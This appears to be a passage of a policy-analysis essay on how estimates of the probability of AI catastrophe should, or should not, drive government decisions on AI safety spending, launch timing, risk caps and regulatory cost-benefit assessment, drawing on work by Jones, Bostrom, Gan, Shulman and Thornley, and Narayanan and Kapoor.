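In Jones's second model, with a risk aversion parameter of 2, society adopts AI at a risk of 4.8 percent and rejects it at 5 percent. A wrong choice near this cut-off does little harm, but further away, wrongly adopting AI can do much more harm than wrongly rejecting it. Rejecting AI when the true risk is 0.4 percent forgoes a gain of about 5 percent in expected wellbeing, while adopting it when the true risk is 50 percent reduces expected wellbeing by about 47 percent. A planner who can't decide between those two estimates should therefore adopt AI only if the higher one has less than about a 9 percent chance of being right.

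When the planner chooses a launch date, the recommended wait is zero until the assumed risk reaches a threshold, then grows quickly as the risk rises. Below the threshold, even the first month of waiting loses more lives than it saves, so if safety work lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, the advice is to launch at once whether the risk is 1 percent or 15 percent. Without any safety progress, waiting doesn't lower the risk, and Bostrom's advice switches from launching at once to never launching when the risk passes 97 percent.

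Uneven safety progress also makes the recommended wait jump as the assumed risk rises. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is already available and researchers can study it before its release. They reduce the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the following year, 5 percent a year for the next five years and 2 percent a year after that. The best wait is 3.6 months at a starting risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years at both 20 and 50 percent, and 6.3 years at 80 percent or more. Each of these waits ends when progress slows down. Raising the risk estimate from 20 to 50 percent therefore doesn't change the recommended wait, but raising it from 50 to 80 percent adds five years.

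A lower assumed risk can change the advice from slowing down to speeding up. In another scenario, AGI is five years away and researchers learn faster once they have it. If the planner can speed up its development, the best launch date is 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived when the starting risk is 50 percent, and 2.2 years after when it is 80 percent.

The thresholds also differ from person to person. In Jones's first model, with a risk aversion parameter of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would accept an annual risk of up to 4 percent, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept only 0.8 percent. In Bostrom's basic timing model, with 10 percent yearly progress, a person with ten years left to live would want a launch once the risk fell to 48 percent, while a person with sixty years left would wait until it fell to 13 percent. A government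 that uses one national average hides this conflict between rich and poor and between young and old.

### The two models at 0.4, 5 and 50 percent

Jones's second model and Bostrom's models all use a one-time risk of extinction as an input, so an analyst can enter the same figure in each. The table uses 10 percent growth for Jones's model and 10 percent yearly safety progress for Bostrom's models where they allow waiting.

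| Model | 0.4% | 5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, risk aversion close to 1 | Adopt | Adopt | Reject |
| Jones, risk aversion 2 | Adopt | Reject | Reject |
| Jones, risk aversion 2, AI halves the death rate | Adopt | Adopt | Reject |
| Bostrom, now or never | Launch | Launch | Launch |
| Bostrom, with waiting | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years |
| Bostrom, with waiting, discounting and better lives | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 8.4 years |

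Raising the assumed risk from the superforecasters' estimate of about 0.4 percent to the AI researchers' 5 percent changes the advice in only one row, where 5 percent is barely above the 4.9 percent cut-off. Allowing for survivors lowers the researchers' figure to about 2.5 percent, and Jones's planner would then adopt AI in that row too. The choice between the superforecasters' and researchers' estimates can also determine whether a large safety budget is worthwhile. For slowdown, the choice between 5 and 50 percent matters more because it changes the advice in four of the six rows.

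The models disagree most about a 50 percent risk, which Jones's planner always rejects and Bostrom's accepts either at once or after research has reduced it. Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about how long people would live. If AI lowered the death rate as far as Bostrom assumes, to 1 in 1,400 a year, Jones's cut-off with a risk aversion parameter of 2 would rise from 4.9 percent to about 50 percent. Both authors assume a particular gain in life expectancy without evidence for it, and that assumption moves the cut-off by about the width of the full range of expert estimates of the risk.

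## Checking whether another assumption matters more

Inputs other than life expectancy may also affect the result as much as the probability of catastrophe does. Analysts usually find out which input matters most by running a one-way sensitivity analysis, in which they change one input at a time, hold the others fixed and record how much the result changes.

At a baseline risk of 5 percent, the illustrative programme's expected benefit is five times its cost. The formula multiplies the risk, the share of it removed and the value of the lives at stake, so a fivefold fall in any one of them brings the net benefit to zero. The 5 percent risk could be five times too high, since the superforecasters' figure is thirteen times lower. The share removed could be too, because nobody has measured it. It is harder to argue that the value of a life is five times too high, because the correct value would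 then be $2 million, far below what American regulators use.

The result of a one-way analysis therefore depends on how wide a range the analyst gives each input. Group medians for AI risk run from 0.12 percent among the sceptics in the eight-week discussion to 25 percent at the Summit on Existential Security, a 200-fold range, and the AI Futures Project's 75 percent for a full-speed takeoff is 600 times the sceptics' figure. Some of that spread arises because the estimates cover different events and periods. Most other inputs get a range of less than tenfold, and an analyst who compares a 200-fold range for AI risk with a threefold range for another input will nearly always find that the risk matters more.

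### The other inputs to Jones's budget

Jones gave every input in his spending model a similar range. His baseline budget is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, and each row below changes one input.

| Input and baseline value | Low and high values | Budget, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without safety spending, 1% | 0.5% and 2% | 8.3% and 23.2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove, 50% | 20% and 80% | 5.9% and 20.8% |
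| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, 50% | 20% and 80% | 7.2% and 12.5% |
| Value of a life, $10 million | $5 million and $15 million | 8.3% and 20.2% |
| Length of the dangerous period, 10 years | 5 and 20 years | 16.9% and 10.2% |
| Future generations counted, none | None and one | 15.8% and 29.5% |

On these ranges, the risk matters no more than the share of it that money can remove. Varying either one moves the budget by the same 14.9 percentage points, because the top of each range is four times the bottom and the two inputs enter Jones's equation only as a product. If the risk instead runs from 0.12 to 50 percent, the budget runs from zero to 55 percent of GDP, and no other row changes it nearly as much.

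The other inputs should be tested over ranges as wide as the risk's. Counting a hundred future generations instead of none would multiply the estimated loss by about 200 and raise the justified budget to 66 percent of GDP, which is more than a 50 percent risk would justify if only people now alive were counted. The moral question of whom to count can therefore matter as much as the risk forecast.

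The effectiveness of spending is also less certain than a range of 20 to 80 percent suggests. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate less than about 15 percent of the removable risk, Jones's equation gives a budget of zero. The budget peaks at about 16 percent of GDP when effectiveness is a little under 50 percent, then falls to about 7 percent when effectiveness reaches 99 percent, because very effective safety work needs less money. An analyst who looks only at the budget will underestimate how much effectiveness matters. The recommended spending eliminates 15 percent of the removable risk at 20 percent effectiveness and 87 percent at 80 percent effectiveness.

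Changing one assumption at a time, as the table does, also misses the effect of changing several together. Halving either the risk or the removable share lowers the budget to 8.3 percent of GDP, but halving both lowers it to 0.6 percent. Jones found that the cases with no spending mostly combine a low risk with ineffective safety work.

All these budgets count the cost of only one of the ten years of spending. If the full cost is included, the same budgets apply to a baseline risk of 10 percent instead of 1 percent, except in the rows on the length of the dangerous period. The ranking of the other inputs stays the same. At a 1 percent risk, the budget is then zero in every row except the one that counts a future generation, where it is 2.7 percent of GDP.

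### What Jones's simulations average

Jones ran 10 million simulations that varied five inputs at once. Each drew a risk between 0 and 2 percent, a removable share between 0 and 100 percent, an effectiveness between 0 and 99 percent, a value of life between $5 million and $15 million, and a dangerous period of 5 to 20 years, with every value in a range equally likely.

| Simulations | Mean budget, share of GDP | Runs with no spending | Runs with at least 1% of GDP |
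|---|---|---|---|
| Risk up to 2% | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Risk up to 2%, one future generation counted | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Analysts who run the simulations still have to make a judgment about the probability, because they have to choose its range. A range of 0 to 2 percent implies an 81 percent chance that the risk is above the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and no chance that it is as high as the AI researchers' 5 percent. Extending the range to 10 percent raises the mean budget by 12.6 percentage points.

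In each run, Jones calculated what a planner should spend if the planner knew every input exactly. A real ministry has to set one budget before it knows the inputs, so the mean of the calculated budgets isn't the best budget either. Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, call the same practice in climate economics an averaged sensitivity analysis, because each run settles all the uncertainty before the first decision.

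Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 percent and the other inputs keep their baseline values. A planner who knew the risk would spend nothing in the first case and 22.7 percent of GDP in the second, an average of 11.3 percent. A planner who doesn't know the risk should use its average, 1 percent, because the expected benefit of spending rises in proportion to the risk. The best single budget is therefore 15.8 percent of GDP. Across all of Jones's first set of inputs, the best single budget is close to 11 percent of GDP by a rough calculation, not 8.1.

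The error can also go the other way. Once the full cost of the spending is included, the recommended budget is zero in more than four fifths of the first set of runs. The mean is still positive, because a few runs produce large budgets and none can produce a negative one, but the best single budget is zero. If the risk can reach 10 percent, the best single budget is about 5 percent of GDP, so in this case whether to spend anything depends on the choice of risk range.

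### A cap on monthly risk

The productivity of safety research is the strongest rival to the probability, and it matters most for proposals to limit the pace of AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, lists four such proposals:

- a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models
- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers and for published safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent
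- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research
- a cap on the existential risk each company creates, for example 1 percent a month

The group prefers the cap if a government can run it well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. A company could earn permission to advance by making its systems safer, for instance by using less efficient but safer algorithms. But the assessors would have the same disagreements as today's forecasters, and companies would press them for low estimates.

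The 1 percent comes from the worked example behind the AI Futures Project's 75 percent risk for an 18-month takeoff at full speed. In that example, regulation cuts the risk to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. A 40 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Spread evenly across three companies and 18 months, that is about 0.95 percent per company per month. The group notes that this is lax compared with American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

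A monthly cap also does little to limit the total risk unless someone limits the number of months. Three companies that each stayed at exactly 1 percent a month would together create a 42 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months and a 60 percent chance over 30 months.

### How fast safety research has to work

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a government can promise both a cap on risk and a limit on delay. The limit is 12 months at every stage of development, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress halted. Gan's cap is 4.92 percent a month for all companies combined, or about 1.6 percent each.

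In Gan's scenario, the final AI system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows if nobody had done any safety research. Research therefore has to halve the danger 5.8 times. If all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at Gan's central estimate of productivity, or 17.2 months in total. The government has 30 months, because development takes 18 months at full speed and can be delayed by up to 12. If safety research were only 57 percent as productive as the central estimate, the halvings would take all 30 months. Below that level, no rule can meet both the danger cap and the limit on delay.

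A company that reaches 57 percent can still fail, because it also needs computing power to build the system. Gan's solution is to spend the first year only on safety. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company can then follow its original development path a year late, using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and devote the rest to safety. The company can keep both promises under this plan if productivity is at least 69 percent of the central estimate. At that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, but customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of five years' value. If the government can rule out productivity below the central estimate, another plan reduces customers' loss to 4.1 percent.

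If research is less productive, the cap can raise the total risk. Gan also simulated a simpler rule that slows development just enough to stay under the cap, still assuming a 75 percent risk at full speed. If research is half as productive as in the central case, the rule delays development by 25 months. If it is a quarter as productive, the rule delays development by 52 months and raises the total risk by 20 percentage points, because a low monthly risk adds up over the longer delay.

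The central estimate is a guess. Gan took the AI Futures Project's illustrative fall in risk from 75 to 40 percent, treated it as the effect of a 12-month pause, and calculated that a month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. The result also depends on whether lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. If half of that knowledge doesn't carry over, the year-of-safety plan needs productivity slightly above the central estimate.

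Gan then repeated the analysis with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent and got the same two thresholds, 57 and 69 percent. But Gan also lowered the cap in proportion to the risk each time, down to 0.18 percent a month at a 5 percent risk, so the matching thresholds don't show that the probability hardly matters. The table uses Gan's formulas to show what happens if the cap stays at 4.92 percent. Productivity is a percentage of the central estimate.

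| Full-speed risk | Both promises impossible below, cap lowered with the risk | Both promises impossible below, cap fixed | Year-of-safety plan works above, cap fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 57% | 57% | 69% |
| 25% | 57% | 35% | 46% |
| 10% | 57% | 21% | 32% |
| 5% | 57% | 11% | 21% |

If the cap is fixed, the probability matters a great deal. With a full-speed risk of 5 percent and the central value for productivity, companies would stay under the cap without slowing down. Productivity alone determines the result only if the government sets the cap as a fraction of its estimate of the full-speed risk.

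Gan's companion paper on who should give up computing power for safety research shows a similar limit. Customers should give it up if they could use more than 63.5 percent of all computing power once development ends, and otherwise capability research should contribute too. That threshold is the same at a 25 percent risk as at 75 percent, so the probability doesn't affect who should give up computing power. It does affect whether the sacrifice is worth making, because the same sacrifice by customers cuts a 75 percent risk by 24 points, to 51 percent, but a 25 percent risk by only 11 points, to 14 percent.

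People who agree that the danger is serious already disagree about how productive safety research is. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reads Anthropic's Dario Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk that small would take many years and therefore an international agreement. Lifland's colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 would gain about a year, which they think is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover. Evidence on how much danger a year of safety research removes would settle that argument, but a more precise p(doom) would not.

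### When the probability dominates

The probability matters most when the policy is fixed, people roughly agree on what it would achieve, and credible estimates of the probability fall on both sides of the break-even point. A ministry deciding whether to fund the illustrative programme is in that position if it accepts that the programme removes a tenth of the risk. The probability also matters most near the point where a budget first rises above zero, and when a government has already set a risk cap and wants to know whether companies must slow down to meet it.

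The choice of probability matters less once every credible estimate is on the same side of the break-even point. A ministry that has narrowed the risk to between 5 and 50 percent will fund the programme whichever figure it picks, so it gains more from checking whether the programme works. In decisions about slowing AI development, the speed of safety progress and the planner's risk aversion can each matter more than a large change in the probability.

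When both the risk and the programme's effectiveness are in doubt, the analyst should vary them together. The illustrative programme breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. To do that, it has to remove 26 percent of the risk if the baseline is 0.38 percent, 2 percent if the baseline is 5 percent, and 0.2 percent if the baseline is 50 percent. A minister who is confident that $3.4 trillion of safety work could remove 2 percent of the risk, but doubts that it could remove 26 percent, needs to know whether the baseline is closer to 0.38 or 5 percent. A minister who doubts that it could remove even 2 percent should first examine what the spending would achieve.

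## How government impact assessments handle a risk without an agreed probability

Before a government adopts a costly rule, its officials usually write a regulatory impact assessment, which sets out the rule's purpose, the alternatives, and what each option would cost and achieve. Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that an executive order by President Clinton has required American agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993. *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the US Department of Transportation's online FAQ, explains that a rule qualifies if it has an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, whether in costs, benefits or transfers of money.

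A rule against AI catastrophe could qualify for a full analysis on its benefits alone. If American lives are together worth $3,400 trillion, as in the illustrative programme, lowering the yearly risk of extinction by 1 in 34 million is worth $100 million. But an agency that puts no number on the risk may count only the compliance costs, which could be too small to trigger a full analysis.

### American and British guidance

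American agencies follow Circular A-4, a guide to regulatory analysis that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first issued in 2003. It covers only formal rules. It usually doesn't apply to decisions about funding dangerous research, for example, as Phillips-Robins (2022) points out in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*.

Under the 2003 text, agencies assume by default that society is neutral towards risk, so a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. OMB dropped this assumption when it revised the guide in November 2023, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). The revision let agencies use a certainty equivalent, the certain loss that people would find as bad as the gamble. OMB's formula for it used a risk aversion parameter of 1.4. At that value,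 a 1 percent chance of losing 90 percent of one's income is as bad as a certain loss of 3.7 percent, about four times the expected loss of 0.9 percent.

The change would have raised the value of preventing a disaster that leaves survivors destitute. It would have had less effect on the value of preventing deaths, because the value of a statistical life already comes from people's own choices about risk.

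The revision also set a default discount rate of 2 percent a year, replacing the 3 and 7 percent that OMB had told agencies to use. Lowering the rate from 7 to 2 percent raises the benefit of Shulman and Thornley's package against global catastrophes from $646 billion to $1.04 trillion.

In *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) asked OMB to go further and explicitly include catastrophic and existential risks in the scope of analysis. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's list of changes between the draft and the final version includes none that deal specifically with such risks.

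The revision applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024, and the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025. A White House memorandum of 12 February 2025 brought back the earlier circular.

British officials appraise policies using HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), which describes appraisal as assessing the costs, benefits and risks of different options for achieving the government's objectives. Unusually, British guidance has put an official number on catastrophic risk. In HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, the standard discount rate for the first 30 years is 3.5 percent a year, including 1 percentage point for "catastrophic risk".

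The Treasury's 1 percent a year covers events such as natural disasters that could disrupt a project, not human extinction. It also includes a small premium because public projects tend to pay off most when the country is already doing well. If the whole figure were an annual probability of catastrophe, it would imply a 9.6 percent chance over a decade and 63 percent over a century, far above the AI researchers' 5 percent.

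This allowance lowers the present value of future benefits, even when the policy exists to prevent a catastrophe. At a discount rate of 3.5 percent, a benefit of £1 in 30 years is worth 36 pence today. Without the allowance, it is worth 48 pence. An official who has already modelled the chance of an AI catastrophe should therefore check that the discount rate does not count it a second time. The official should also check which rate is in force, because HM Treasury changed its approach to discounting on 28 October 2026, according to the update history of *The Green Book* (2013).

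### Break-even analysis in practice

Under the 2003 circular, an agency that cannot quantify an important benefit can work out how large that benefit would have to be for the rule to cover its cost. Officials call this threshold or break-even analysis.

The method suits terrorism because officials can estimate the cost of a rule and the damage from an attack much more easily than the chance of one. The Department of Homeland Security used it for its 2008 REAL ID rule on secure driving licences. It calculated how far the rule would have to lower the yearly chance of an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 for its benefits to equal its costs.

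Suppose a security rule costs $1 billion a year and an attack would do $100 billion of damage. The rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by 1 percentage point. Someone who expects an attack every 20 years, a 5 percent yearly chance, has to believe the rule would stop at least one attack in five to support it. Someone who expects an attack every 200 years should reject the rule even if it works perfectly, since the yearly chance is only half a percentage point to begin with. The agency can do this analysis without choosing a probability, but the minister who reads it still needs a rough one to decide on the rule.

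For some disasters, analysts can estimate the probability from past events. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Spending $32 billion a year on prevention therefore breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. Pandemics that severe have occurred about once a century, which suggests a yearly chance of about 1 percent, so the spending has to remove a fifth of the risk, which Shulman and Thornley think it easily could. One or two pandemics allow only a rough estimate of frequency, and there are no past AI catastrophes from which to make one.

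### When an assessment leaves the probability out

Phillips-Robins wrote in 2022 that no public regulatory cost-benefit assessment had tried to calculate the value of regulating misaligned or hostile general AI, mitigating pandemics, or preventing bioterrorism. Some of the climate models behind the official US estimate of the harm from carbon dioxide also ignored extreme outcomes, and the Supreme Court has let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero in some circumstances.

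Leaving out the probability has the same effect on the total as setting it to zero. For example, an AI safety rule might cost companies $2 billion a year and prevent $0.5 billion of fraud a year. If the agency lists a lower risk of catastrophe as a further benefit but does not quantify it, the summary table will show a net loss of $1.5 billion a year, which looks like a reason to drop the rule.

A break-even calculation, by contrast, divides $1.5 billion by $3,400 trillion and shows that the rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly risk of extinction by about 1 in 2.3 million. The table compares this with three estimates, each spread evenly over its period. LeCun gave no period for his figure, so the last row assumes a century.

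| Estimate | Yearly risk | Share the rule has to remove |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 5% over 100 years | 1 in 1,950 | 0.09% |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,500 | 0.9% |
| Yann LeCun, at most 0.01% | 1 in 1 million | 44% |

The choice between the researchers' and the superforecasters' estimates determined whether the $3.4 trillion programme was worth funding. That choice hardly matters for a rule of this ordinary size if the rule removes at least 1 percent of the risk. Zero is therefore a poor substitute for an unknown probability, because it is lower than nearly every published estimate.

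Omission can also make a bad rule look good. If the agency recommends the rule anyway and cites the unquantified benefit as its reason, it is in effect valuing that benefit at $1.5 billion a year or more. It could give the same reason for a rule that costs a hundred times as much. In the 2023 revision, OMB asked agencies to display a table of important unquantified effects prominently. That would help readers notice the omission, but they would also need the break-even figure to judge how much it matters.

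An agency can avoid valuing the catastrophe by using cost-effectiveness analysis, in which officials look for the cheapest way to meet a target set in advance. The AI Futures Project's cap on each company's risk, 1 percent a month, could be such a target. But whoever chose that cap has already decided how much safety is worth.

Another option is the precautionary principle, under which governments act against extreme threats even when nobody can say how likely they are. Phillips-Robins rejects it, using the example of a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 percent chance of a serious flaw that the trials missed. A regulator who always avoids the worst possible outcome would have to refuse the drug. The principle is also hard to apply to AI, because building advanced AI might destroy humanity, while forgoing it might mean losing cures for terrible diseases.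 Governments also can't use the principle to decide how much to spend, because no affordable measure brings the risk to zero.

### What ordinary rules already justify

Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States would spend far more on preventing catastrophes if it applied its existing cost-benefit rules consistently. In their view, governments don't need new principles to take catastrophes seriously.

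They take their risk estimates mainly from Toby Ord, who puts the existential risk over the next century at 10 percent from AI and 3 percent from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 percent. Ord gets his AI figure by multiplying two judgments, a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20 percent chance that it then leads to existential catastrophe.

Shulman and Thornley check these figures against others. Their own estimate for nuclear war is about 3 percent. Metaculus forecasts imply a 7.6 percent chance that an engineered pandemic will cut the world's population by at least a tenth by 2100. For AI, they cite Joe Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10 percent by 2070 and the 5 percent median from AI Impacts' 2022 survey. They call the AI estimates the most speculative because human-level AI, unlike nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, did not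 exist when they wrote.

If the three risks are independent, Ord's figures combine to 17 percent per century, from which Shulman and Thornley derive 1.85 percent per decade. They calculate that an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Most of the spending they propose is on disease. They allow $176 billion for measures such as prototype vaccines and better protective equipment, a figure based on the Biden administration's 2023 budget, and $122 billion for a network that would monitor wastewater for new pathogens. They allow up to $10 billion each for nuclear measures and for research on AI safety and governance. With a small sum for enforcing the treaty against biological weapons, the total is about $320 billion, but they assume a cost of $400 billion to be safe.

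The table uses break-even analysis to show how much the package must lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade for its benefits to cover its $400 billion cost. All rows use Shulman and Thornley's valuations except the fourth and fifth, which change only the discount rate.

| Valuation of the benefit | Worth of a 0.1-point cut | Cut needed, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| $7 million per life, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | 0.062 |
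| The same, only Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion | 0.077 |
| $100,000 per healthy year of life, 7% | $412 billion | 0.097 |
| $7 million per life, 3% | $945 billion | 0.042 |
| $7 million per life, 2% | $1.04 trillion | 0.038 |
| $11.8 million per life, 3% | $1.61 trillion | 0.025 |

The package passes in every row if it cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. With Shulman and Thornley's preferred figure of 0.5 points, the benefit in the last row is over 20 times the cost. They defend the 0.1-point figure by asking readers to imagine a vast number of worlds that all fit what we know about ours, and to consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 of every 1,000. This thought experiment makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it.

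The result also depends on Ord's figure for AI, which accounts for more than half of the combined risk. If an official replaced his 10 percent with the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, the combined risk would fall to about 0.85 percent per decade. If the package still removed one eighteenth of that risk, its benefit would fall to about $300 billion on the most cautious valuation of a life, and it would fail the cost-benefit test. This substitution somewhat understates the benefit, because the superforecasters were estimating extinction, while Shulman and Thornley count any event that kills 5 billion people. At the effectiveness Shulman and Thornley prefer, the package would pass with either figure for AI.

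The AI part of the package is much more likely to be worth its cost than the package as a whole. At $10 billion, it breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 65,000 over the decade. That is 3 percent of the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk for a decade, again assuming the risk is spread evenly over time. A ministry that accepts the lowest of the well-known medians might therefore reject the $400 billion package and still fund its AI research.

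### Can such a number justify a costly rule?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that calculations like these should not guide governments. They say a forecaster could try to convince a sceptic by appealing to similar past events, a tested theory, or personal judgment, but that all three fail for AI.

Car insurers use past events to estimate risk. They may disagree about which drivers to compare a customer with, but the choice might change the estimate by only about 20 percent. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and most of the uncertainty is about those two questions.

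Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilization, but theory makes it possible to estimate the probability of one. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can then estimate how big an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and government behavior, and no comparable model exists for either. Estimates of that risk therefore rest on judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think no track record can validate such judgment for an event this rare and unfamiliar.

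Their objection is partly about legitimacy. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans the open release of AI models, it owes an explanation to the people and companies who would have benefited, and a panel's median estimate of 3 percent is not an explanation. They also doubt that officials understand the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent.

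Phillips-Robins had answered part of this case two years earlier. A policymaker has to choose, and doing nothing is one of the options. An official who rejects the $2 billion rule therefore acts as if it lowers the yearly risk by less than 1 in 2.3 million. Psychological biases distort probability estimates, but they also distort the intuitions that would replace those estimates.

Supporters of forecasting add that words like "negligible" and "speculative" also express estimates of how likely something is, only less precisely. Governments also have to judge risks such as nuclear escalation, which have hardly any precedents. When a forecaster gives a number, others can see whether it changes after new evidence.

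Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting under their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader also asked why governments should not equally want policies that work well if the risk is high. These are good objections, and Narayanan and Kapoor need to give their claim about restrictions the kind of support they demand from forecasters.

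The argument from legitimacy is stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. This is a view about who should bear the consequences of ignorance, and it does not depend on the size of the risk. It counts most against bans and pauses, which fall heavily on particular companies and users, and much less against publicly funded safety research, which costs taxpayers money but prohibits nothing. A government could consistently accept a rough probability as grounds for spending $10 billion and demand better evidence before outlawing a product.

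The baseline for a new AI rule can include whatever safety work companies would do for their own reasons, so another reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here. The reader argued that AI lacks a clear baseline. For an asteroid, an analyst can estimate the danger if nobody acts, and for climate change there is a reasonably clear picture of emissions without climate policy. AI has no such picture, in the reader's view, because companies try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

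The low break-even figures are a problem because, when $3,400 trillion is at stake, a minuscule reduction in risk can justify almost any rule, and anyone can claim a minuscule reduction. Phillips-Robins recalls that some scientists suggested a particle accelerator had a tiny chance of destroying the Earth. If extinction is bad enough, that suggestion alone might have been reason to ban accelerators. Phillips-Robins proposes treating a calculation that relies on a very low probability of an enormous benefit as a starting point, and requiring the agency to explain plausibly in words how the policy would work. Claims of enormous benefits also deserve more suspicion than claims of modest ones, because an error in the analysis is often the more likely explanation.

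Such an account matters especially when a rule could backfire, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to do. Suppose the $2 billion rule has a 60 percent chance of lowering the yearly extinction risk by 1 in 100,000 and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. The average reduction is 1 in 500,000, worth $6.8 billion a year, so the rule easily passes a cost-benefit test. If the two chances are equal, the average reduction is zero and the rule loses $1.5 billion a year. An agency assessing such a rule should therefore spend more effort on whether it makes catastrophe less likely than on whether the baseline is 0.38 or 5 percent.

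## How analysts and campaigners justify and quote risk figures

An economist using a model to calculate a safety budget or a launch date has to enter a probability of AI catastrophe, although a government agency can leave it out of its assessment. Few economists estimate the probability themselves. They choose a figure that looks cautious, try several, or borrow one, and their reason for the choice limits what conclusions their results can support. Campaigners, journalists and politicians then repeat the figures, often without the reasons for choosing them.

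### Figures chosen to look cautious

In his spending paper, Jones cites the AI researchers' median estimates of 5 and 10 percent but uses 1 percent in his own model, calling it "a reasonable benchmark". In that model, a higher risk never lowers the budget, so a large budget that makes sense at 1 percent also makes sense to anyone who thinks the risk is higher.

But Jones's 1 percent is less cautious than it seems next to the researchers' 5 and 10 percent, because it covers a shorter period. The researchers' 10 percent has no time limit, and their 5 percent covers a century or more, while Jones needs the risk for one dangerous period. He introduces the 1 percent as a risk over the next two decades, then enters it in the model as a risk over "the next decade or so". Spread evenly over 100 years, 5 percent is about 0.5 percent per decade. Jones's figure is therefore equal to the researchers'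 if it covers two decades, and double theirs if it covers one. It is also 10 to 20 times the superforecasters' figure when that is spread the same way. Only people who expect much of the century's danger to arrive soon can treat 1 percent as a lower limit.

Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. He treats the pandemic as a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and says the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response. He writes that many experts believe the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. The abstract of the book-chapter version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, gives the period as "the next decade or two". The survey he cites can't confirm either wording, because none of its questions covered a period that short. If the risk were spread evenly over time, the researchers' median for a decade would be above 0.3 percent and the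 superforecasters' far below it.

He concedes that nobody thinks the 4 percent was the ideal amount. He and two colleagues had earlier calculated that society would pay 28 percent of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a 0.44 percent mortality rate. The comparison makes a large safety budget look less outlandish, but it doesn't help determine how large the budget should be.

Growiec and Prettner start from the lowest estimate they can find, Yann LeCun's, but their headline result for him uses a risk about two hundred times higher, which is the risk once AI has already taken over. In a note under their table, they warn readers not to attribute the component probabilities to the people named in it, but they later describe a 1 percent chance of misalignment as consistent with LeCun's estimate. They also give his estimate as "a confident 0%" in one passage and as below 0.01 percent in the table. The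 difference matters because someone who believes the risk is zero would pay nothing to remove it.

Whether a risk figure is conservative depends on the conclusion it supports. A low risk makes safety spending harder to justify, so Jones chooses a low figure, as do Growiec and Prettner. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by Bostrom, argues that launching superintelligence fairly soon would raise the life expectancy of people now alive. A high risk makes that conclusion harder to support, and Bostrom stresses that it holds even on very pessimistic assumptions. Jones's 1 percent would not be conservative in an argument for launching. When an author calls a risk figure conservative, readers can check whether it works against the author's own conclusion.

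### Several figures at once

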